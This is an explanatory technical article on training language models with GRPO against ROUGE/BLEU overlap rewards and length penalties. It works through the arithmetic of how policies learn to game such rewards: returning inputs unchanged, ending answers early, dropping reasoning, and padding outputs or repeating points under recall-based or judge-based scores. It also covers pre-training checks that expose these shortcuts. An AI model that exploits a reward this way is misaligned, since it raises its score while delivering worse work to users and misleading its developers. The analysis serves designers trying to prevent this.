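# Copying and length collapse in reinforcement learning with overlap rewards and output-length limits

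## How a language model is trained on a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores for its own writing. The model writes several outputs, a program scores them, and an update makes outputs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, may come from people, from a second model trained to judge, or from a simple formula. Some formulas need very little computation, such as counting the words an output shares with a text written in advance or measuring the output's length. Both can raise the score while the writing gets worse. A model rewarded for shared words may return its input unchanged, and a model penalized for long outputs may stop too early or skip steps that a hard problem needs.

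### Policy, rollout and reward

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token.

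The vocabulary includes an end-of-text token, which ends the output when the software draws it. The length of an output therefore depends on this token's probability, which training can change like any other. If an update makes the token more likely after fifty words, outputs get shorter, even if nobody intended that.

A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy during training. Sampling is random, so the same prompt gives different rollouts, some better than others, and training uses those differences. The reward is a number assigned to each rollout. Lambert describes the basic update in lecture slides on reinforcement learning for language models. For each token, the training algorithm computes the change to the model that would make the token more likely, then scales that change by how good the output was.

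### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) measures how good a rollout is by comparing its reward with the average reward of several rollouts of the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO as a less computationally demanding variant of an older method, PPO. PPO trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average. GRPO is still in use, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the open-source training library TRL, implements it.

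A step begins with a prompt, from which the trainer samples a group of G rollouts (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). It scores each one, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the advantage of rollout *i*:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of that rollout. Suppose that four rollouts earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update then lowers the probabilities of the tokens in the first rollout and raises those in the last. A clipping rule keeps the step small: once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion, commonly 20%, the objective offers no further gain for moving it in the same direction.

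If the rewards are instead 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52, the advantages are exactly the same as before. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a difference of 0.01 can drive as strong an update as a difference of 0.2. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, a study of training on tasks whose answers no program can check, warn that this step can amplify meaningless differences when the rewards in a group are close together. Some versions of the formula, such as the one in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), add a small constant to the denominator, but this matters only when the standard deviation is close to zero.

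When all the rewards in a group are equal, the numerator is zero for every rollout and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this is true no matter how many of the rollouts were wrong. A policy whose rollouts have lost their variety, a state called entropy collapse, produces such groups repeatedly because near-identical rollouts tend to earn near-identical rewards.

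In this form of GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update cannot reinforce a good paragraph and discourage a bad one within the same output. The end-of-text token gets that advantage too. If the best rollout in a group happens to be short, the update makes stopping at that point more likely, whether or not the shortness contributed to the reward.

The original objective also averages over the tokens of each rollout, so the same advantage has less effect on each token of a long output than on each token of a short one. Tokens in short rollouts are therefore reinforced more strongly when the advantage is positive, and tokens in long rollouts are penalized less when it is negative. The direction of any resulting pressure on length depends on which rollouts have positive advantages. Mintlify's *GRPO Trainer*, a third-party copy of the TRL documentation, advises against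 this averaging and lists a different default, which divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch.

The remaining part of the objective is the KL term, a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and compares its token probabilities with those of the policy. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the penalty for each token as q − ln q − 1, where q is the starting model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. If the two agree, q is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the policy has doubled the probability, q is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* multiplied this by a weight of 0.04, leaving less than 0.01. Papers often call the frozen copy the "reference model", but it is unrelated to the reference text against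 which a metric scores an output.

The KL term can slow a collapse, but it penalises useful departures from the starting model as well as harmful ones. According to Mintlify's copy of the documentation, TRL turns the term off by default by setting its weight to zero, and then does not load the starting model.

### Reasoning and final answer

In each rollout, many current models first write out reasoning, also called chain of thought, to work through the task, and then write the final answer, which is the part the user wants. The reasoning is in the model's context when it writes the answer, so it changes the probability of every word in the answer.

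A reward may depend on only one of the two parts. An overlap metric normally compares the final answer with the reference, a human or model-written text that serves as the standard, and does not score the text before the answer. Two rollouts with the same answer then get the same reward, even if one contains five hundred tokens of reasoning and the other none. The reasoning affects the reward only through the answer, so where that effect is weak, a policy can lose its reasoning without a drop in reward.

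The reward that Xu and colleagues propose scores the sampled reasoning instead of the policy's own answer. It replaces that answer with the reference and measures the probability the policy assigns to the reference's words after the reasoning. Reasoning that makes the reference more probable earns a higher reward. The answer has no direct protection, since the reward doesn't depend on it. Xu and colleagues note that a group in which every answer is bad still yields clear advantages, so they add separate yes-or-no checks on the answers.

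Whether the reward is based on the answer or the reasoning, the update changes the probabilities of the tokens in both, unless the designer excludes one part from the update.

### Overlap with a reference: ROUGE and BLEU

ROUGE comes from research on summaries and BLEU from research on machine translation. Both count the words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference. Take this reference of ten words:

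*the committee approved the new budget after a long debate*

and this output of eight:

*after a long debate the committee approved it*

Precision is the share of the output that matches the reference. Seven of the eight output words occur in the reference (all but "it"), so precision is 7/8, or 0.88. Recall is the share of the reference that the output covers, which is 7/10, or 0.70. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either is low. Here it is 0.78. These three scores make up ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words in any order. A repeated word counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so writing "the" ten times does not raise the score.

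ROUGE-L accounts for word order by finding the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the example, that series is the four words "after a long debate", so precision falls to 4/8, recall to 4/10 and F1 to 0.44. If the output had read "the committee approved it after a long debate", the series would have been seven words and F1 would have stayed at 0.78. Moving one phrase to the front hardly changes the meaning but lowers F1 by a third of a point.

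BLEU uses only precision, calculated separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, combines the four values by taking their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. In the example the precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, and their geometric mean is 0.50.

Precision alone would favour very short outputs. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a two-word translation, "of the", in which both words and the only word pair match the references. They therefore multiply the precision score by a brevity penalty. If the output has c words and the reference has r words, the penalty is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. For an eight-word output and a ten-word reference, the penalty is e^(−0.25), or 0.78, and the BLEU score is 0.39. Outputs longer than the reference get no separate penalty, because their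 extra words already lower precision.

BLEU's designers meant it to score a whole test set. They computed the brevity penalty over all the sentences together, to allow some freedom in each one, and cautioned that scores for single sentences often differ from human judgment. Reinforcement learning scores each rollout separately, so it uses BLEU where it is least reliable. A low score also doesn't prove that the writing is bad. In the designers' tests, a human translator scored only 0.26 against two references.

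Overlap metrics are attractive as rewards because counting matching words takes almost no time and needs no trained judge, whereas a judging model has to run alongside the policy throughout training. Papineni and colleagues wanted a substitute for human evaluation, which could take months and which nobody could reuse for the next version of a system. These metrics also suit reinforcement learning because GRPO and related methods need only the score itself. Ordinary training needs a score that changes smoothly as the model changes, and a count of matching words does not.

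*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used ROUGE as a reward in this way and reported that its model's ROUGE-1 score on news articles rose from 38.3 to 41.2 out of 100. It also warned that a model can score higher on such a metric without its output becoming more readable or relevant. A later result supports this warning. Xu and colleagues trained a model on ROUGE-L to revise scientific paragraphs, and it won only 40.8% of comparisons with its own starting model, where 50% would mean the two were equal.

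### Limits and penalties on length

Longer outputs cost more money because the model must run again for every token, both in training and in use. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question with a maximum of 1,024 tokens each, so each question could take up to 65,536 tokens. Long reasoning often accounts for most of the cost, so designers have a reason to limit it.

A hard limit is the number of tokens at which the trainer cuts off the output. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the limit is 1,000 tokens. Correct rollouts of 400 and 990 tokens both earn 1, because length doesn't affect the reward below the limit. A rollout that needs 1,010 tokens usually earns 0, even if its reasoning is sound, because the cutoff removes the end of the answer or all of it.

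A length penalty lowers the reward gradually as the output gets longer or departs from a target length. With a deduction of 0.0001 per token, the correct rollout of 400 tokens earns 0.96 and the one of 990 tokens earns about 0.90. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even this small difference can produce large advantages. If every answer in a group is correct, the advantages depend only on length. Without the penalty, that group would produce no update.

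### Three failures and a harmless change

An unchanged copy is an output identical to the text the model was asked to revise, simplify or correct. It can be fluent and of normal length, so a plot of output length will not reveal it.

An answer is cut short when it ends before covering what the task requires. The trainer may have cut it off at a hard length limit, often in mid-sentence. The policy may instead have learned to produce the end-of-text token too soon, in which case the answer can look finished.

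A policy drops its reasoning when it writes little or none before the answer and its answers get worse as a result. The answer may keep its usual length, so the lengths of the reasoning and the answer need to be counted separately. Length collapse is the common name for a drop in the length of either part that lowers quality.

Shortening is harmless when quality holds. If a policy used to check a simple sum three times and now checks it once, it uses fewer tokens, which lowers the cost of the run. The length curve may look the same as in a collapse, and the training reward may rise in both cases, so only a separate measure of quality can distinguish harmless shortening from collapse.

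## Scoring copied, cut and padded texts before training on an overlap metric

Before training, a designer can find out which outputs an overlap reward favours by scoring texts that take no skill to produce and comparing them with ordinary outputs from the starting model. Good candidates are the source text returned unchanged, an answer with its end cut off, and an answer with extra words added. The check uses the same scoring code as the trainer and needs no special hardware. If one of these texts scores as well as a genuine attempt at the task, the policy can raise its reward by moving towards that text.

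### How often an edit has to succeed

Suppose the task is to revise a paragraph, as in the ROUGE-L experiment by Xu and colleagues. The source and the reference revision each have 100 words, and 90 of them match. When output and reference are equally long, precision, recall and F1 all equal the number of matches divided by that length. An unchanged copy of the source therefore gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.90.

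Now consider two edits, each also 100 words long. A good edit finds four of the ten words in which the source differs from the reference and replaces them with the reference's words. It has 94 matches and scores 0.94. A bad edit leaves those ten words alone and changes ten others that the reference kept, so it has 80 matches and scores 0.80. If a policy's edits are good with probability p and bad otherwise, their average score is 0.94p + 0.80(1 − p). This is higher than the copy's 0.90 only if

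p > (0.90 − 0.80) / (0.94 − 0.80) = 0.71

A policy whose edits succeed 60% of the time averages 0.88, so it would earn more by not editing at all.

The threshold depends on how much a bad edit loses against the copy (0.10 here) and how much a good one gains (0.04). Even a perfect match with the reference would score only 0.10 more than the copy, while a bad edit can score up to 0.90 less. The largest possible gain is smaller still in proofreading, where a reference may change two words in a hundred. A perfect correction then gains 0.02, and an edit that spoils four words loses 0.04, so perfect corrections have to be more than twice as common as such failures for editing to score higher than copying on average.

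This calculation counts an edit as "good" only if it matches the reference. If the source has "utilize" and the reference has "use", a policy that writes "employ" gains nothing, because neither "utilize" nor "employ" matches. If the policy improves a sentence that the reference left unchanged, it loses a match for every word it changes. A policy can therefore fall below 71% even if a human editor would accept most of its edits.

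### The same example in a GRPO group

A group of one copy, one good edit and two bad edits has rewards of 0.90, 0.94, 0.80 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of about 0.062. The copy's advantage is (0.90 − 0.86)/0.062, or about +0.65. The table gives the other advantages in this group and the advantages in groups with more good edits.

| Edits in the group besides one copy | Advantage of the copy | Advantage of each good edit | Advantage of each bad edit |
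|---|---|---|---|
| One good, two bad | +0.65 | +1.30 | −0.97 |
| Two good, one bad | +0.09 | +0.79 | −1.66 |
| Three good | −1.73 | +0.58 | – |

The copy has a positive advantage whenever it scores above the average of the edits it is compared with, which happens when fewer than 71% of those edits are good. If two of three edits are good, the success rate is 67%, just below the threshold, so the copy's advantage is barely positive. If all three are good, the update pushes strongly against copying.

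In the group with one good edit, that edit still gets the largest advantage, so the update reinforces it more than the copy. But the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the copy's +0.65 leaves the three edits with a total of −0.65. Copying also works the same way on every paragraph, whereas a good edit needs different words each time, so the tendency to copy is likely to carry over from one prompt to the next more easily than any particular improvement.

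The policy can end up copying even if it doesn't produce complete copies at the start. A bad edit that spoils five words scores 0.85 and one that spoils ten scores 0.80, so a policy that edits badly earns more with each change it leaves out. Training can gradually reduce the number of changes until none remain. Groups of identical copies then produce no update, so the reward doesn't bring the editing back.

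In practice, one can sample several outputs per prompt from the starting model and compare their mean score with that of the unchanged source. This doesn't require sorting edits into good and bad or estimating p, because the mean already includes both kinds in their real proportions. The comparison should be made separately for each prompt, because GRPO compares rollouts only with others from the same prompt. A copy may score lower than the sampled outputs on average over the dataset but still score higher on a third of the prompts.

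### Copies and cut sentences in text simplification

Researchers in text simplification, the task of rewriting sentences in plainer language, commonly report such scores beside those of their models. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (Ryan, Naous and Xu, 2023) reports them for MultiSim, a collection of 27 datasets in 12 languages. Ryan, Naous and Xu trained versions of mT5, a multilingual language model, on pairs of original and simplified sentences. They compared these models with two baselines, the original sentence unchanged and the original sentence without its last 20% of words. The BLEU scores below are out of 100.

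| Dataset | Unchanged copy | Last 20% cut | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (English) | 92.81 | 88.11 | 88.26 |
| WikiAuto (English) | 45.40 | 41.31 | 37.95 |
| PaCCSS-IT (Italian) | 36.76 | 28.77 | 49.57 |
| German News | 7.29 | 7.13 | 6.57 |

On ASSET, copying every sentence did better than any model, and cutting off the end of every sentence did almost as well as the best model. On WikiAuto, both baselines beat all the models. Copying had the highest BLEU score on 19 of the 27 datasets in the collection. Ryan and colleagues did not train on BLEU. They used it only to check grammar and meaning, and relied on SARI, a metric that also accounts for added and deleted words, to measure simplicity. Their figures therefore don't prove that reinforcement learning on BLEU would have led to copying, but on most of these datasets a BLEU reward would have ranked an unchanged sentence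 above the trained model's output.

ASSET has ten reference simplifications for each sentence. Extra references make BLEU fairer to paraphrases, since a word sequence counts if it occurs in any of them. They probably also raise the score of a copied source sentence, because only one of the ten writers needs to have kept a phrase for it to count. Adding references therefore doesn't protect against copying, and the designer should score the copy again afterwards.

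On PaCCSS-IT, the copy loses by almost 13 points. On German News, the references share so few word sequences with the originals that copies, cut sentences and model outputs all score about 7. Such a reward contains very little information about quality, yet GRPO can still turn differences of a fraction of a point into full-sized updates.

If a pair's reference is identical to its source, the copy scores 1.00 and any edit lowers the score. Before training, Ryan and colleagues measured the BLEU score between the two sentences of each pair and kept only pairs scoring between 10 and 70. The upper limit removed identical sentences, and the lower limit removed wrongly matched ones. A designer can apply the same filter to the prompts for a reinforcement learning run.

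### Copying parts of the input from a weak start

The data and the metric determine the threshold for editing, but whether a policy exceeds it depends on how often the policy succeeds when training begins. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, T5-base, on several text-generation tasks with rewards including ROUGE and BLEU. In CommonGen, the model has to write a sensible sentence that uses every word in a given set. In ToTTo, it has to describe highlighted table cells. The starting model did very badly at both, and the trained policies learned to repeat parts of the input.

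A copy of the input is one text worth scoring before training. If a CommonGen prompt contains four words and all four occur in a ten-word reference, copying the prompt gives a precision of 4/4, a recall of 4/10 and a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.57, and a clumsy sentence could easily score lower.

Ramamurthy and colleagues attribute the repetition to the KL term, which penalized departures from a starting model that could not do the task and so pushed the policy towards nonsense. The repetition became less severe when they first trained the model on example outputs and measured departures from that version instead. The copying threshold suggests another reason why this could help: a model that has seen examples succeeds more often, so it would give up more reward by copying the input. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations. They found the extra stage unnecessary for news summarization,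 where the model already had some ability without it.

### When one more word raises F1

An overlap metric also determines when it pays to stop writing. Let m be the number of matches, L the length of the output and R the length of the reference. Precision is m/L and recall is m/R, and combining them gives

F1 = 2m / (L + R)

Each additional word adds 1 to the denominator. If it matches the reference with probability p, it adds p to the expected number of matches, and expected F1 becomes 2(m + p)/(L + R + 1). This is higher than before only if p(L + R) > m, which is the same as

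p > m / (L + R) = F1 / 2

Adding a word raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching is greater than half the current F1. When several words are added together, the expected fraction that match must be above that same threshold.

To see the rule at work, take this reference of twenty words:

*the city council voted on monday to close the bridge for six months while engineers repair its rusted steel supports*

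and this paraphrase, also of twenty words:

*on monday the council decided to shut the bridge for half a year so engineers can repair its steel supports*

The complete paraphrase has 13 matches and an F1 of 0.65, but the score does not rise steadily as the output gets longer. After ten words, at "for", the output has 8 matches and an F1 of 16/30, or 0.53. The next four words, "half a year so", match nothing and lower F1 to 0.47. The score does not rise above 0.53 again until the seventeenth word, "repair".

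At the tenth word the threshold is 0.27. If the policy writes the rest as above, five of the ten remaining words match and continuing raises the score. If its continuations usually contain only two matches in ten words, the expected F1 of the full output is 20/40, or 0.50, and stopping at "for" would score higher. The sentence would then break off before giving the length of the closure or the reason for it. Rollouts that happen to end there score above the group's average, so the update makes stopping there more likely.

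The threshold rises with F1, up to a maximum of 0.5. An output with an F1 of 0.8 gains from another sentence only if more than 40% of the new words are likely to match. Details that the policy cannot predict well, such as a figure or a reason, are least likely to match, so the reward favours leaving them out even where the reader needs them most. When F1 is low, the reward favours adding words instead. At an F1 of 0.2, any word with more than a 10% chance of matching raises the expected score, so adding a stray "the" or "in" may raise it.

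### Why ROUGE-L can favour an early end

ROUGE-L uses the same formula, with m as the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. A new word raises m only if it extends this series, and at some points no word can. Ding and Soricut (2017), in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, analysed this problem for a method that builds an output word by word and measures how much each possible next word would add to the reward.

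If the reference is "a man walks slowly down a street" and the output so far is "a", every remaining word of the reference would extend the shared series from one word to two. "Man" and "street" therefore gain equally, although "street" skips most of the sentence. If the method picks "street", the series reaches the last word of the reference. Only the end-of-sentence symbol can then make it longer, because the reference also ends with that symbol. The F1 of "a street" is 4/9, or 0.44, and adding any third word lowers it to 0.40. The output therefore ends with five of the seven words missing.

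This argument covers only the next word. If the output continued as "a street man walks", the series "a man walks" would have three words, so a longer continuation can recover. GRPO scores complete rollouts, so it can reinforce such a recovery if the policy samples one. Ding and Soricut used the average of the F1 scores for single words, pairs and triples as their main reward, and never tried ROUGE-L in that role. They included triples because pairs alone do not determine what should follow a common word. For example, "a man" and "a street" both occur in the reference.

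The method still tended to stop early, because it chose the best next word at each step without considering what could come later. To correct this, it added a separate reward of −1 whenever the end-of-sentence symbol appeared before the output reached the length of the reference. It multiplied the rewards by 10,000 at the steps where those rewards applied, which in effect ruled out an early end at those steps. The correction works only during training, since there is no reference to measure against afterwards, and it assumes that the reference has the right length.

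On newspaper headlines, the full method scored 37.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, compared with 35.2 for ordinary training. Ding and Soricut report no run without the end-of-sentence correction, so its share of the gain is unknown. They report that another correction, a reward of −1 for writing the same word twice in a row, removed phrases such as "political political political crisis" but raised ROUGE-L by only about 0.1 points, so a designer watching only the metric would hardly have noticed the repetition or its removal.

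### Precision rewards cutting and recall rewards padding

F1 penalizes both omitted and extra words, but some rewards use only precision or only recall. The effect is visible when three texts are scored against the twenty-word reference about the bridge: the complete paraphrase, the fragment "the city council voted", and a padded version that adds forty words from the news article, five of which match.

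| Output | Words | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete paraphrase | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Four-word fragment | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Paraphrase with forty extra words | 60 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The fragment scores highest on precision, the padded text on recall, and the paraphrase only on F1. Adding a word raises expected precision only if its chance of matching is greater than the precision so far. Once every word matches, another word cannot raise precision, and it lowers expected precision if there is any chance it won't match. Recall never falls as the output gets longer, and any added word with a chance above zero of matching raises its expected value, so training on recall does not reward a policy for stopping before the length limit.

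A recent case shows that this can happen even when the score has passed a careful test. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic model, which reads two answers to a question, writes criticisms of them and names the better one. To reward sound criticism, they compared the model's points with a human critic's. A separate language model extracted the points from both texts and judged which ones agreed. The score therefore measures overlap between arguments, not words, but precision, recall and F1 are calculated the same way.

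Before choosing a score, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and measured how often each candidate score agreed with the labels. Recall agreed most often, at 93.9% in its strongest version, compared with 91.8% for F1. But with recall as the training reward, the critic learned to write too many criticisms, since each one might cover another of the human's points. The training reward rose while benchmark results fell. Wang and colleagues abandoned recall for this reason, though they give no figures for the decline.

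The labelled test measured how well recall sorts the critiques that a model already writes, but training then moved the model towards critiques unlike those. Scoring a single critique padded with every objection the designer could think of would have shown, before training, that recall does not penalise excess objections.

Problems continued with F1. In longer runs, which also used a trained model to predict the score, the critic began to repeat the same criticisms. Its responses became very long, the reward for criticism rose implausibly, and the reward for naming the better answer fell. ROUGE-1 caps the credit for repeated words, but a language model that compares arguments has no such built-in cap. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to check first whether the critic was repeating itself. For any reward that relies on a judging model, the padded test texts should therefore include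 one that repeats a correct point.

### Summarizers trained on ROUGE

The 2017 summarizer by Paulus and colleagues, whose ROUGE-1 score rose by almost three points, is an early case in which people also rated the outputs. Paulus and colleagues trained the same model in three ways: next-word training on reference summaries, next-word training followed by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a mixed objective that continued the next-word training alongside the reinforcement learning. Five people rated each summary of 100 news articles for readability and relevance on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it.

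| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word training | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed objective | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote the least readable summaries by a wide margin. Its most common fault was ending summaries with several short, unfinished sentences. In one example about a motor race, the summary starts with two sound sentences but ends with fragments such as "In 11 races" and "And". That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the other two models' summaries scored 41.6 and 44.0.

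The F1/2 rule may explain this, although Paulus and colleagues do not give an explanation. At a ROUGE-L score of 0.39, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has at least about a 20% chance of extending the sequence of words shared with the reference. A common word or a likely name can have that chance even when it is not part of a sentence.

They also tried ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly. This also fits the rule if the reward was the F1 version they report elsewhere. ROUGE-2 scores on these articles were only about 0.15, so a new word was worth adding even if it had only an 8% chance of completing a matching pair. Padding is therefore more likely to raise the reward when even good outputs score low on the metric. Choosing between ROUGE-L and ROUGE-2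 can change the output length even though neither formula contains a length target.

The mixed objective lost about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 but had the best ratings on both scales. Its next-word part lowers the probability of continuations that are rare in human summaries, such as one-word sentences, which the ROUGE reward does not penalize. The result supports overlap rewards, because people rated summaries slightly higher when ROUGE-L was added to ordinary training.

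In news summarization, the opening of the article is the obvious copy to test. The first three sentences scored 39.2 on ROUGE-1 in earlier work that Paulus and colleagues cite, more than their own model scored after next-word training. A high score for copied text is less alarming here than in revision, because journalists put the main facts first and a summary may reasonably repeat them. In a 2020 experiment on similar articles, evaluators rated the first three sentences 6.23 out of 7 on average and the reference summaries 5.54. Part of the difference came from length, since the copied openings were about 50% longer, but many references also left out a main point or added facts that were not in the article. Someone has to read the copied text and decide whether it would be an acceptable answer before treating its score as a warning.

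### Selecting the best of N samples

Ready-made test texts reveal only the shortcuts that the designer thought of. Best-of-N sampling can reveal others, also without training. The designer samples N outputs for each prompt from the starting model, keeps the one with the highest reward, and asks people to judge its quality. As N grows, the reward has more influence on the selected outputs. If quality rises with N, optimizing the reward improves the outputs, at least at first. If quality levels off or falls while the reward keeps rising, training on that reward is likely to have the same result.

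In the 2020 experiment, researchers applied this test to ROUGE. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post from a model that had learned from examples, picked the one with the highest ROUGE score, and had people compare it with a human-written reference. They repeated the test with reward models they had trained to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. Picking by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than picking by reward model, and at a substantially lower level of human preference. Quality also fell faster after that point.

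Training a policy hard against an early learned reward model also failed, because the reward model's scores eventually ran opposite to human preferences. But ROUGE was a weaker guide from the start. On pairs of summaries from models trained on examples, it matched the human choice about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On pairs from the better model that the researchers had trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%. ROUGE may therefore become a less useful reward as the policy improves.

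Best-of-N is limited because it can select only from what the starting model already writes. The KL divergence between the selected outputs and the starting model is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for 8 samples and 6.6 for 2,048. By the same measure, the final reinforcement learning policies in the 2020 experiment had moved 14 to 18 from their starting model. At equal reward, people judged the outputs of the two methods to be about equally good, which supports using selection to preview the results of reinforcement learning. Bad selected outputs are therefore a strong reason to change the reward, but good ones are evidence only for the range of rewards that selection reached.

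For a revision task, the designer can learn much about what the reward favours before anyone judges quality. With 64 samples per prompt, the designer can count how many of the top-scoring samples are unchanged copies, and compare their average length and number of edits with those of all the samples. If the top-scoring samples contain far fewer edits than average, the reward already favours copying among the texts the policy will produce early in training.

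## A paragraph-revision model trained on ROUGE

A good revision of a scientific paragraph keeps most of the original words, so an overlap reward is likely to favour copying. Xu and colleagues trained a language model on this task with ROUGE-1 F1 as the reward, and the model frequently returned the paragraph unchanged. The ROUGE run was a baseline for their own reward, R3. They published the study in June 2025 and revised it in early 2026, repeating the comparison with a newer model, more data and two further tasks.

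### Revising a paragraph after peer review

Each prompt contained a paragraph from a scientific paper, the text around it and the reviewers' comments on the paper. The model had to revise the paragraph in response to the comments, not all of which were relevant to it. The reference was the revision the paper's authors had made. The paragraphs came from ParaRev, a collection of original and revised paragraphs, and the surrounding text came from *CASIMIR* (2024), a corpus of full scientific articles in several versions with their reviews. The 2025 experiment used 4,800 samples.

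Xu and colleagues used GRPO, with 16 rollouts per prompt, to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which already wrote out its reasoning before answering. To measure quality, they had a GPT model and a Claude model compare each revision with GPT-4o's revision of the same paragraph. A win rate of 50% would mean that the trained model was as good as GPT-4o. They also had the judges compare the unchanged original paragraph with GPT-4o's revision.

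| Output | Win rate, GPT judge (%) | Win rate, Claude judge (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraph, unchanged | 13.2 | 23.0 | 545 |
| Starting model | 43.8 | 48.6 | 1,095 |
| Trained on ROUGE-1 | 31.1 | 42.8 | 570 |
| Trained on summed certainty, strict length control | 31.1 | 44.0 | 587 |
| Trained on summed certainty, relaxed length control | 47.9 | 51.0 | 1,038 |
| Trained on R3 | 51.8 | 58.8 | 743 |

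Training on ROUGE-1 lowered the win rate by 12.7 points with one judge and 5.8 with the other. It also cut the average output to about half its former length, only 5% longer than the unrevised paragraph. Xu and colleagues give no unit for length, so only the proportions are informative. R3 beat ROUGE-1 by 20.7 points with the GPT judge and 16.0 with the Claude judge, according to their table, but their text swaps the two margins.

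### Estimating how often the model copied

Neither version of the study reports a copy rate, so "frequently" could mean a fifth of the paragraphs or most of them. The win rates allow a rough estimate.

Let c be the share of unchanged copies among the outputs of the ROUGE-trained model. Suppose that these copies win as often as the original paragraphs did (13.2% with the GPT judge) and that the remaining outputs win as often as those of the starting model (43.8%). The average then has to satisfy

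13.2c + 43.8(1 − c) = 31.1

which gives c = 0.42. The same calculation with the Claude judge's figures gives 0.23. If the remaining outputs were as good as those of the R3 model, the estimates would rise to 0.54 and 0.45. Even if every edited paragraph had beaten GPT-4o, the Claude figures would leave room for at most 74% copies.

These estimates assume that copied paragraphs are typical. If the model mostly copied paragraphs that needed little work, its copies would win more often, and the true share of copies could be higher. The calculation also cannot distinguish an unchanged copy from a paragraph with one trivial edit. The model's win rates were about twice those of the unchanged text, which suggests that it had not stopped revising altogether. Counting the outputs identical to their inputs would have measured the share of exact copies directly, with very little computation.

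### High overlap in the successful run

The R3 run also ended with high overlap. The ROUGE-L score of the model's revisions rose from about 0.4 to 0.7, although ROUGE was not the reward. A revision that makes the same changes as the authors will share most of its words with theirs, so a good reviser would be expected to score high, as would a copier.

The output lengths help explain why the two are hard to tell apart by score. Suppose the reference is about as long as the original paragraph, 545 units, and the starting model's output has the average length of 1,095 units and an F1 of 0.4. By the F1 formula, 328 of those units match the reference. If the model cut its output to 570 units by deleting only unmatched text, F1 would rise to 0.59 even though none of its edits had improved.

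Deleting down to 743 units in the same way, the average after R3 training, would give 0.51. Reaching 0.7 at that length takes about 450 matches, over a third more than before. By this rough calculation, the R3 model removed excess text and recovered more of the authors' wording. Its outputs were a third shorter than the starting model's and won more often, so some of the starting model's text was probably unnecessary.

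### Why summed certainty hides the effect of reasoning

R3 and the simpler reward it grew out of both use the probabilities of the reference tokens after the policy's reasoning, which Xu and colleagues call the model's certainty. The simpler reward is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Dividing the sum by the number of reference tokens makes no difference in GRPO, because all the rollouts in a group share one reference and the advantage formula removes the scale.

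Most tokens of a long reference have nearly the same probability whatever the reasoning was. Some are words such as "the", some are predictable from the sentence so far, and in a revision many repeat the source. In their datasets, Xu and colleagues found that typically only 2–3% of the reference tokens changed noticeably in probability with the reasoning, and often under 1% in a set of legal contracts.

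Suppose that good reasoning raises the probability of 3 tokens in a 100-token reference by 0.3 each. The sum of the probabilities then rises by 0.9. If the other 97 tokens vary independently from rollout to rollout, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of √97 × 0.1, or 0.98, which is larger than the gain from good reasoning. If the reference has 400 tokens and the same 3 respond to reasoning, the noise doubles while the gain stays at 0.9.

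Xu and colleagues derive the general rule for a reference of t tokens with one informative token. That token's contribution to the advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√t if the other tokens vary independently, and in proportion to 1/t if they tend to rise and fall together.

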